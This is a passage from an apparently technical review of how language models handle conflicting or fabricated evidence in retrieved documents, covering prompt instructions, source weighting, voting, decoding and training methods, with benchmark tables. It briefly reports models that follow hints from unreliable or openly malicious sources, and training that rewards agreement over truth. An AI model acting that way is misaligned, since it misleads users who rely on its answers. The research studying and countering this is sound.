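| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
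| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| Average | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

General instructions to be cautious hardly affected trust in impossible statistics. They slightly raised trust in sound statistics in five of the six models, perhaps because a model that examines its sources more carefully detects that only the analyst described a study.

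Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made any model selective, and that even the checklist produced "blanket skepticism". The statistical instruction did have that effect in five models, where trust in impossible and sound statistics fell by similar amounts, differing by at most 0.04. Opus 4.5 was an exception, because its trust in impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and its trust in sound ones by only 0.05.

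The checklist widened the gap between sound and impossible statistics in all six models, by 0.05 for OLMo and by 0.12 to 0.21 for the others, so it doesn't fit the description at all. If this test had about 1,900 trials per condition, as the main experiment did, the standard error of each figure would be at most about 0.02, and only OLMo's increase could plausibly be chance.

Apart from shifts of 0.01, no model met the strict standard of lowering its SPI for impossible statistics without also lowering it for sound ones. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a drop of 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 discounted impossible statistics the most. Its SPI for them fell to 0.19, about what it gave a bare claim without any instruction, so an analyst who cited them no longer gained anything by describing a study. But its SPI for sound statistics also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42.

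In Haiku 4.5, OLMo and Qwen3, the gap widened because trust in the sound analyst rose. Their trust in impossible statistics stayed the same or rose, and Qwen3's went from 0.24 to 0.36. An operator who added the instruction to guard against fabricated numbers would have made Qwen3 more likely to trust them.

The test materials may explain some of the lost trust in sound evidence. The "sound" public-health message reports a correlation of 0.71, and Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data between 0.62 and 0.75, so a model that applied the second check could reasonably doubt it. The p-value in the "sound" marketing material is also inconsistent with its confidence interval, at least under an ordinary t-test.

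The checklist also draws attention away from the supposed marketing flaw, which depends on there being only 14 regions. One item is to check whether the p-value fits the sample size, but the message mentions 60,000 users, and a p-value of 0.00003 is unremarkable for a sample that large.

Only the retention chat gives a clean test, because its interval is provably impossible, but the published changes average all three scenarios. Opus 4.5's average fell by 0.39, a total of 1.17 across the three. A single scenario can contribute only about 1, so Opus 4.5 must have discounted at least one of the other figures as well.

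### Choosing a wording

The table gives a rough guide for an operator, based on these older models.

| Instruction | What to expect | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate sources critically | Almost no change | Almost none | The original problem |
| Rate the source first | Slightly more weight for reliable outlets | Longer answers | Outlets that the model misjudges |
| Make a Bayesian update | Slightly more weight for reliable outlets | Correct answers abandoned | Partial moves towards false claims |
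| Check the first answer | More correct answers kept | Possibly fewer wrong answers corrected | Conflicts between documents on which the model has no answer of its own |
| Ignore repetition | Less influence for exact copies | Less weight for separate sources that agree | Reworded copies |
| Check that statistics are consistent | Less trust in most statistics | Sound evidence usually loses almost as much | Telling sound from faulty |
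| Apply a statistical checklist | A wider gap between sound and faulty statistics | A large loss of trust in sound evidence in some models | Flaws that aren't on the list |

The checklist is the strongest of these for statistical claims, but the right choice depends on the model and the documents. By the break-even calculation above, it does more good than harm in GPT-5.4 when more than 15% of the statistical evidence is faulty, in Opus 4.5 above 32% and in Sonnet 4.5 above 40%. In a library of vetted reports where one in 20 has a serious flaw, it would do more harm than good in all three, but it would help with Haiku 4.5, OLMo and Qwen3, because they gave more weight to sound evidence. The break-even share is lower if a fabricated figure could do far more damage than a neglected sound one, as with drug doses.

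An instruction to judge sources may also fail when the only source is unreliable, as it did for OpenAI's o3 with fan fiction in the SMeL Test.

An operator can run the before-and-after test on their own system using real pages with sound statistics, a copy of each page with one number changed to something impossible, and a page that conflicts with both. If the instruction lowers the model's trust in the originals as much as in the altered copies, the operator should leave it out.

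## Scoring and combining sources outside the model's answer

A prompt instruction leaves the model to weigh the sources, but an operator can build some of that weighing into the pipeline. Before the model answers, software can remove passages from unreliable sites, rank them lower, or attach a description of each site. It can also have the model judge each passage separately, merge copies of the same report, and combine the judgements with a fixed formula.

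### Filtering, weighting and describing sources

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFACT, a fact-checking test that compares the first three options. The researchers took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had ruled true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of them.

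Three small open-weight models from 2024 then used the five paragraphs that best matched each question to answer it. The source ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

- **Filtering** removes pages from sites with low credibility before the ranking step.
- **Weighting** ranks paragraphs by relevance + 0.8 × credibility. The credibility score is either graded from 0 to 1 or rounded to 0 or 1.
- **Source background** puts a written description of the site next to each paragraph.

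The table shows accuracy and macro-F1 on the 611 questions, in percent. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for "yes" and "no" questions. It is more useful here because a model that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / 46.0 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Filtering, direct answer | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
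| Weighting, graded score | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Weighting, rounded score | 68.1 / 63.6 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 74.5 / 67.7 |
| Background, direct answer | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Plain RAG, step by step | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Background, step by step | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Plain RAG, warned of false passages | 72.2 / 63.3 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 76.1 / 70.7 |
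| Background, warned of false passages | 74.5 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 70.1 | 73.7 / 69.0 |
| Majority vote over paragraphs | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Background, paragraphs judged separately | 76.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |

(The 46.0 for Qwen2 in the first row is probably a misprint, since filtering has the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of 69.9.)

Source background raised accuracy the most, but only by 0.8 points on average, or about five questions in 611, when each background row is compared with the plain row that uses the same kind of prompt. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama, but no like-for-like comparison in their table shows a gain near that size. Filtering made almost no difference. Weighting lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, probably because it replaced relevant paragraphs with less relevant ones from more credible sites.

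Describing each source's credibility in the prompt still leaves the model to weigh the sources. In a sample of Llama's errors, the model often followed three low-credibility sources over a single authoritative one.

Weighting looks much better in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), which multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source. On 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the weak sources in that collection could be identified from their metadata, and precision measures which documents the system retrieved, not whether a model answered correctly.

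### When the ratings are wrong

All three methods depend on someone having rated the site. For sites that Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover, Ge and colleagues had a language model write a description from search results. Adding these descriptions raised accuracy under weighting by 2 to 3 points, so part of the earlier loss may have come from how the formula treated unrated sites. Accuracy under filtering fell by up to 4 points, perhaps because the generated ratings caused useful pages to be removed. On sites with known ratings, the automatic rating method chose the right one of three levels only 70% of the time. In one case it labelled a campaigning blog, Tax Research UK, highly reliable, and the model relied on the blog and gave a wrong answer about the British deficit.

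For a site with no reliability rating, the average rating of similar sites is a safer default than zero. A score of zero would treat the missing rating as evidence that the site is bad, which it isn't.

Ratings can also be biased or out of date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits any bias in Media Bias/Fact Check. Updating the ratings regularly helps with gradual changes in a source's reliability, but not with sudden ones, such as when someone hacks a trusted account.

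When a good outlet gets a claim wrong, filtering out weaker sites can remove the pages that correct it. A weighted combination keeps those pages, so enough independent weaker sources can still outweigh the outlet. Separate ratings for each subject would also help. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its baselines an older statistical method that estimates a source's expertise in each domain.

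### Judging passages one at a time

When sources share a prompt, a persuasive or repeated passage can affect how the model reads the others. Wu (2026) argues in *Split the Labor* that the model should read each source separately and return a fixed record with its conclusion, a reliability category, its reasons and the source's identity. A formula then combines the records. A misreading stays confined to one record, an auditor can trace each conclusion to its source, and the formula can return no answer when the evidence is weak. Pradhan and Goley's results also suggest that separate reading helps, since their models found an impossible statistic far more often when they reviewed a message by itself.

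Direct tests are scarce and don't settle the matter. Wu used company records to compare how well separate reading and one joint prompt identified why a case had ended as it did. Both methods scored 0.614 on the main measure, F1 averaged over cases, but separate reading had higher precision. The test included only 33 cases, too few to detect a difference of 0.05. Wu also excluded every case whose reason was impossible to determine, so the test couldn't show whether separate reading helps a system withhold an answer.

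In a second test from CONFACT, shown in the last row of the table above, the model judged each paragraph with its source background, then read all the judgements and decided. Compared with giving the model the same background and having it answer directly, this raised Llama's accuracy by 4 points but lowered Qwen2's by 11 and Mistral's by 13. The prompt for single paragraphs required a yes or a no, so even a paragraph that didn't address the question produced a verdict. The same problem may explain why the majority vote answered "no" to almost everything. A fairer test would let the model reply that a paragraph contains no answer.

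Even with better prompts, a model that reads one page at a time can't detect that two pages share a paragraph, or that two seemingly conflicting dates, like those for Toyota, refer to different things. The combining step has to check for both.

### Voting with estimated reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that estimates how reliable each source is without outside ratings. The system answers each question from one source at a time and lets the model reply "I don't know". A second model discards answers that the source's documents don't support, and a third groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then takes a weighted vote among the remaining answers.

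The weights come from a set of practice questions without known answers. As in the bookstore study by Dong and colleagues, the program alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources' accuracy. It starts by giving every source an equal vote, then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers. With N sources, a source with a score of r gets the weight Nr − 1, which approximates the Bayesian weight fairly well. For example, with nine sources and nine possible wrong answers, a source that is right 90% of the time counts 1.6 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time, compared with 1.7 times under the exact Bayesian weights.

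In one test, Llama 3 8B received nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows accuracy on real search queries from the Natural Questions collection.

| Bad sources out of nine | Plain RAG | Equal vote | Vote with estimated weights | Vote with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
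| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The program could identify the two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked its falsehoods at random from nine options, so the bad sources seldom agreed. If all seven had repeated the same falsehoods, they would have won the first vote and received high scores, and each later round would have confirmed those scores. One safeguard is to include practice questions with answers that somebody has checked, but this brings back some of the manual work.

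The method also gave reasonable estimates for real sources. For two politicians and a social media account, it estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks. News searches return plenty of material about politicians' claims, but Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised subjects offer too few sources to cross-check.

Other defences use no ratings and assume that most passages are sound. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) divides the passages into groups, answers from each group, and in one version builds the final answer from the most frequent keywords. *PRA-RAG* (2026) converts subsets of passages into lists of numbers and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. These designs are suited to cases where an attacker can plant only a few pages. When Hwang and colleagues tested the keyword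 method with seven bad sources, its accuracy was 20.1%, below the model's 25.3% with no documents.

Combining sources by voting also requires a way to treat sources that don't mention a conclusion. Wu gives an example in which a source mentions a conclusion 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and the prior is 20%. If two of three sources mention the conclusion, its probability is 0.39. If two of six do, its probability is only 0.001, even though the number of votes is the same. But a source's silence counts against a conclusion only if the source had occasion to mention it. Most web pages that omit a fact are about something else, so ignoring their silence, as Hwang and colleagues do, is usually right.

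### Merging copies

Hwang and colleagues generated each source independently, so their results don't show what happens when sources copy each other. Grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "There are 24 hours in a day" and "Each day has 24 hours", lets their votes add up, but it doesn't show whether one site copied the other.

Software can easily find word-for-word copies. Reworded copies are harder, because two reporters who separately witness an event will also write similar accounts. A program that merges texts by meaning would therefore discard independent evidence along with the copies. The better approach is to group pages by origin, such as a shared author, wire agency or parent document, and reduce the weight of each group. Wu proposes multiplying each source's log-odds by

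1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where m is the number of sources in the group and ρ measures how strongly their errors go together. At ρ = 0 the sources count in full, and at ρ = 1 the group counts as one source.

Wu derived this rule but didn't run it, and describes it as an approximation. It can be checked against the exact values that Shao and colleagues calculated for their test problems. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.88 independent ones under the rule, and the exact figure was 1.70. At 0.6, the rule gives 1.36, compared with 1.27. The rule therefore slightly overcounts related sources, but is much closer than counting all three reports in full. Estimating the correlation, ρ, is harder than applying the rule when pages don't show where their information came from. Shared mistakes are the best clue, as in the bookstore data, but finding them takes many overlapping claims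 from the same sites.

### Setting a prior for the retrieved text

An explicit rule can also decide between the retrieved text and the model's memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed preference works everywhere. If a share f of contexts is right, a method that ignores f has the average score

f × (score on right contexts) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong contexts)

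This is linear in f. A method that relies on the context does well at one end of f's range and badly at the other, while a system given f can adjust its behaviour as f changes.

Their system has four steps:

1. The model writes down relevant facts from memory in six separate runs. A fact that appears in all six is more likely to be real knowledge than one that appears once.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each fact is to be true and useful, and expresses the result as a verbal hedge.
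3. The model reads the question, the context and the hedged facts. It states separately what the context supports, what it knows itself, and what it concludes.
4. A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability. The user supplies π, the share of contexts expected to be right, and the system shifts every answer that came from the context. It gives the best answer if its probability is above 50% and otherwise abstains.

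The shift is Bayes' rule in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π/(1 − π)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀))

where π₀ is the share of right contexts in training, 25%. Suppose the classifier gives an answer from the context a probability of 40%. If the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, this rises to 86% and the system gives the answer. If the user expects 10%, it falls to 18%.

Pham Van and Tran tested the system on GRACE, a benchmark they built from Wikidata, an open database of facts. GRACE pairs each question with four contexts: one containing the correct answer, one containing a wrong answer, one containing both, and one containing neither. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.5. When correct and wrong contexts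 were mixed and π was set to the true share of correct ones, the system's lead with Qwen was about 26 points at a share of 25% and disappeared as the share approached 100%.

The gains were less consistent on other material. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain an altered fact, the Llama version beat a plain reader by 11 points but lost by 20 to a method that ignores the document and often abstains. The classifier, which was trained on database facts, was overconfident on ordinary passages. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model's own knowledge was poor, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

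Operators also have to supply π, which few of them know. A rough value still moves the answers in the right direction, and operators can estimate it by checking a sample of retrieved pages. A bigger limitation for conflicts between documents is that π applies to the whole context. Giving each source its own π would come close to the Bayesian weighting by reliability, but Pham Van and Tran didn't test that.

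### Contrasting documents as the model writes

Contrastive decoding runs the model under two conditions, such as with and without the retrieved text, and raises the probability of next tokens that are more likely under the first. AdaCAD, a version of this method, gives the context more weight when the two predictions differ more. But a large difference doesn't show which prediction is wrong. On GRACE questions that Llama could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts, compared with 20% for a plain reader.

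Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, contrast the documents with each other instead. The method first asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and records the probability of "yes" as q. For each new token, it then runs the model on every document separately and computes c, which is high when the prediction concentrates on a few tokens. It picks the documents with the highest and lowest q + c and adjusts the token scores:

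new scores = scores with all documents + (difference in q + c) × (scores with the highest document − scores with the lowest)

For example, suppose the highest-scoring document has a q + c of 1.5 and the lowest-scoring has 0.8. The highest-scoring document favours "8%" over "12%" by 3 units of log-odds, and the lowest-scoring favours "12%" by 1. The method adds (1.5 − 0.8) × (3 + 1) = 2.8 to the log-odds of "8%". If the model found the two answers equally likely with all the documents in view, this raises the probability of "8%" from 50% to 94%.

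The main test, DRQA, has 568 questions about invented companies. In each set of documents, one is correct and the others are false, outdated or irrelevant.

| Model | 5 documents, plain | 5 documents, contrast | 10 documents, plain | 10 documents, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

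Gains over plain RAG on four standard question sets ranged from 0 to 1.7 points. Accuracy on DRQA remains very low. A reader who picked one of the five documents at random and copied its answer correctly would score 20%, if the correct document is always among them.

Nearly all of the gain with five documents came from q, since dropping c didn't lower the smallest model's accuracy. But q measures whether a document answers the question, which a false document can also do. The false documents in DRQA also contain hedges, which Li and colleagues added to make them realistic. The method may have succeeded partly by avoiding tentative wording. If so, it would favour a confident falsehood over a careful report. Rerunning the test with the hedges moved to the correct documents would test this. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and an extra run per document for every token, which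 rules out many commercial models.

### Reporting the disagreement

A system can also describe the conflict instead of settling it. Cattan and colleagues had models first name the type of conflict and then answer with that label in view. This raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 9 percentage points across six model settings from 2024 and 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the share rose from 36% to 73% on questions where opinion or research is divided. On questions involving outdated or false information, where one answer is right but the label doesn't identify which source has it, the share rose only from 74% to 76%, a difference of about one question. Even when the model was given the correct label, the share reached only 80%.

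*ConflictRAG* (2026) chooses between factually contradictory documents by having a language model score each one on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The formula for combining these scores gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ more, whether or not those criteria predict the truth. According to the paper, the consistency score can favour a mistaken majority.

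Reporting a conflict is different from refusing to answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has the model label each document before it names the conflict, and allows a refusal only when the documents together can't answer the question.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among the documents. It splits the answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The first score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The second is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side. Lower is better on both, because a claim that mentions the exceptions counts as supported by the documents on either side.

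The program detected conflicts well, with an F1 of 0.94 on 2,293 examples. Prompts asking for balance barely changed the scores. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting pages, 51% of its claims conflicted with at least one page. With detailed instructions to hedge and attribute, 50% did.

Showing a model the detected conflicts and asking it to answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only asked for care with the evidence raised it to 86.8%. The three other models gained about 1 point over that prompt.

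These scores treat all documents as equally reliable. If nine reliable pages support a claim and a conspiracy site contradicts it, the first score counts the claim as fully conflicted, so the model may hedge on a settled fact. A majority of unreliable pages can do more damage. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because most of the retrieved pages were wrong.

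Since the program labels each document separately, it could weight them by reliability. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, and accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%. That is about one more correct answer in nearly 800, too small a difference to show whether ratings help. A better test would use only questions on which reliable and unreliable pages disagree, with ratings that don't come from the model being tested.

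## Training models to weigh evidence by reliability

Software outside the model can use only the ratings and records that someone supplies. Training could change how the model itself responds to sources, and past training may be partly why models weigh them badly.

### Rewards for following a hint

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and rewards. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human ratings can reward agreement over truth. In October 2026, they tested the effect of rewarding agreement, using a small network and 800 made-up four-option questions.

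Each prompt could include a hint naming one of the answers. Hints from a strong source were right 47.5% of the time, while a weak source guessed at random. The network first learned to weigh the hints correctly, adding 1 to the log-odds of the strong source's answer and nothing to the weak source's. The researchers then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, regardless of the source or whether the answer was right. A penalty kept the network close to its earlier behaviour.

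After this training, the network moved substantially towards the weak source's answers, although the strong source still had more influence. Some effect was inevitable because the reward paid for obedience. In theory, a reward R with a penalty of weight β adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, which here is 1/0.6 = 1.67. On a four-option question, that is the correct weight for a source that is right 64% of the time. The strong source's weight would rise from 1 to 2.67, which suits a source that is right 83% of the time. (The actual shifts were different, because training also changed the answers the network gave without hints.)

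Guo and colleagues don't claim that this happened to real models, but they found a similar fault in Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two small models from 2026. They gave each model exam questions with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. The hinted answer became more likely even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of the hinted answer by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still added about 0.44 in both models. The models could move away from an answer, though, as the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma when a professor said that the answer was not X.

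A uniform reward for agreement can explain only part of this. It adds the same amount for every source, which could account for the positive response at 25%. But it wouldn't change the 5.89 difference between a 5% source and a 95% source, and the models showed at most a quarter of that difference. The reward therefore doesn't explain why the models made little use of the stated accuracy.

### Rewards for the right choice

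Rewarding a model only for correct outcomes avoids rewarding obedience, but it doesn't reward well-judged confidence either. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models trained from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice.

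The models learned these puzzles from a player that followed Bayes' rule. They gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, which was almost exactly right. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. This changed the probabilities to 10% and 77%. The models now chose the better option more often, the key after one failure and the hammer after two, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence. A model trained this way on conflicting documents might pick the better source more often while overstating how much more likely that source is to be right.

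The second finding is that reinforcement learning can fail to teach an action the model rarely takes. It works on groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn a new action from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. When the timely switch to the hammer appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. If a language model almost never discounts an impossible statistic, rewarding correct final answers may achieve little until the model has seen worked examples. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters.

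### The stages of one model's training

Pradhan and Goley ran their workplace chat on successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, to find where the weakness they had found with impossible statistics began. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation trains it towards the better of two answers. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The table shows how much more influence, in SPI, an analyst gained from sound than from faulty material.

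| Stage | Sound method instead of jargon | Sound statistics instead of impossible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The model became better at telling a sound method from jargon, apart from a dip at the preference stage. Its response to impossible statistics barely changed, although the last two values are statistically distinguishable from zero. Each value in the last column is an average over three scenarios. Only the retention flaw can be detected from the numbers alone. The other two flaws take specialist knowledge to detect, so the averages may understate how well the model could handle a clear case.

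Preference training and reinforcement learning can't have created the weakness, because it was already there after supervised fine-tuning. It could have come from that stage or from pretraining, since Pradhan and Goley didn't test an earlier version of the model. They suspect the training data is the cause. Published statistics are almost always consistent, so ordinary text gives a model little practice at spotting inconsistent ones, and mathematics problems train it to reason from the given numbers without questioning them. They suggest adding training problems that sometimes have false premises, but they haven't tried this.

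### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, to give the same answer whether or not a table appears twice. They used a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities.

1. They made 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables from 12 invented entities, with newspapers and named people as the sources. They used 1,275 pairs for training and 225 to decide when to stop.
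2. For each pair they wrote a plain prompt and a second prompt that repeats one of the two tables, chosen at random.
3. They made two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen, while the student has a small set of extra parameters that training can adjust.
4. The teacher reads only the plain prompt. The student reads both, and training pushes both of its answers towards the teacher's.
5. A final 200 steps use only the plain prompts, to restore any source preferences that the student has lost.

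The training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on repeated prompt)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.60. The student gives A the same probability on the plain prompt, but only 0.20 when the table for B appears twice. The first divergence is 0 and the second is 0.38, so the loss is 0.31. Training reduces the loss by moving the 0.20 back towards 0.60.

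The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government offices and social media users as sources, neither of which had appeared in training. They also added a prompt asking the model to assess each source's credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Conflict | Preference for the government, before and after | Effect of repetition, before and after |
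|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government against social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

Before training, the unsourced table led the government's by about 16 points when it was repeated. After training, the government's table led by about 12 points despite the repetition. Not all of this improvement is due to training, because the "before" figures come from the original model without the credibility prompt. That prompt alone had weakened the effect of repetition in the Gemma models, though not enough to restore their ranking of sources. The prompt probably also explains why the preference for the government over a social media user rose, since the student was trained only to copy the teacher's weaker preference.

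This method trains the student to be consistent, but no step uses information about which answer is true or which source is reliable. If the teacher favors the wrong source, the student will too. After training, the model also treated two users with a table each more like two users named above a single table, so it may give too little weight to a second user who checked the fact independently. Adding training pairs with independent reports, in which the target probability rises by the correct amount, would address this.

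The test also repeats tables word for word. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would work in their setting, and they don't know whether the training carries over to realistic documents. Training would be most useful for reworded articles, because software can't easily find them.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

A different approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it for accuracy. Igoe and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, and called the result Ibis0. Their data come from published biology, covering drug effects on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and traits. The model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, some for and some against, and states the probability p that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis.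 The reward is based on the Brier score, the squared error of a probability:

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance of support is q, the average reward is

q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model can affect only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 70%, 0.70 for stating 100%, and 0.75 for stating 50%. Exaggeration and excessive caution both lower the average reward. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. A reward based only on picking the right side would average 0.7 for any stated probability above 50%, which is why the puzzle models drifted away from Bayes' rule. The Brier reward also distinguishes between attempts that state different probabilities, so a group of attempts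 can be informative even if none is clearly a success.

A good forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration, which means giving true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. Half the hypotheses in this collection are true, so a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on it but has no discrimination.

Igoe and colleagues trained one version of Ibis0 to answer immediately and another to reason first. Both had an average gap of about 3 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A third version outputs a single number instead of a written answer, and the researchers trained it on another proper scoring rule. It ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5 and 74% for GPT-5.6-Sol, neither of which was trained on this task. Its Brier score was 0.177. Always answering 50% would score 0.25,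 and neither commercial model clearly beat that.

When a model weighs conflicting evidence, the size of each update matters as much as the final probability. Igoe and colleagues compared the models' shifts in log-odds with how much the real odds of support changed. A score of 1 means the updates were the right size, and lower scores mean the models overreacted.

| Model | Update score | If the model multiplies the odds by 10, the outcomes justify |
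|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained, immediate answer | 0.13 | × 1.3 |
| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.41 | × 2.6 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.89 | × 7.8 |

The numerical version of Ibis0 made the best forecasts overall, but it still overreacted to single results. Its forecasts also depended more on the order of the results than those of the other two versions. A developer who looks only at final accuracy could therefore choose a model that weighs individual pieces of evidence badly.

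Training helped much less outside the fields it covered. When the researchers trained the numerical version on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance, as measured by the Brier score. Calibration carried over to the new field, but discrimination, the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones, did not. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the good calibration may partly be an artefact, because exactly half the hypotheses in every field are true. A model that learns to centre its probabilities on 50% will look well calibrated on any such collection, but not on search results that are 90% true. Holding out a field with a different share of true hypotheses would test this.

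Ibis0 reads short structured summaries with no named publishers, persuasive wording or copied reports, so it has had no chance to learn which of these matter. The researchers suggest applying the same approach to conflicts of interest and institutional affiliations. The reward would suit training on these and on confident wording, since a model that gives a bad source too much weight loses points whenever the source is wrong.

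Better probabilities alone may not lead to better decisions, though. When the researchers asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run next, it did no better than the other models. It did better only when a separate program used its probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative.

### Earlier training methods

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a model to spot false documents. In passages that contained the right answer, they swapped it for another name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. They trained FiD, a small question-answering model that reads each passage separately, on the sum of three losses. The first rewarded correct answers, and the second rewarded correctly labelling each passage as original or altered. The third rewarded separating the altered passages from the originals as a group, so that the more numerous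 originals didn't dominate.

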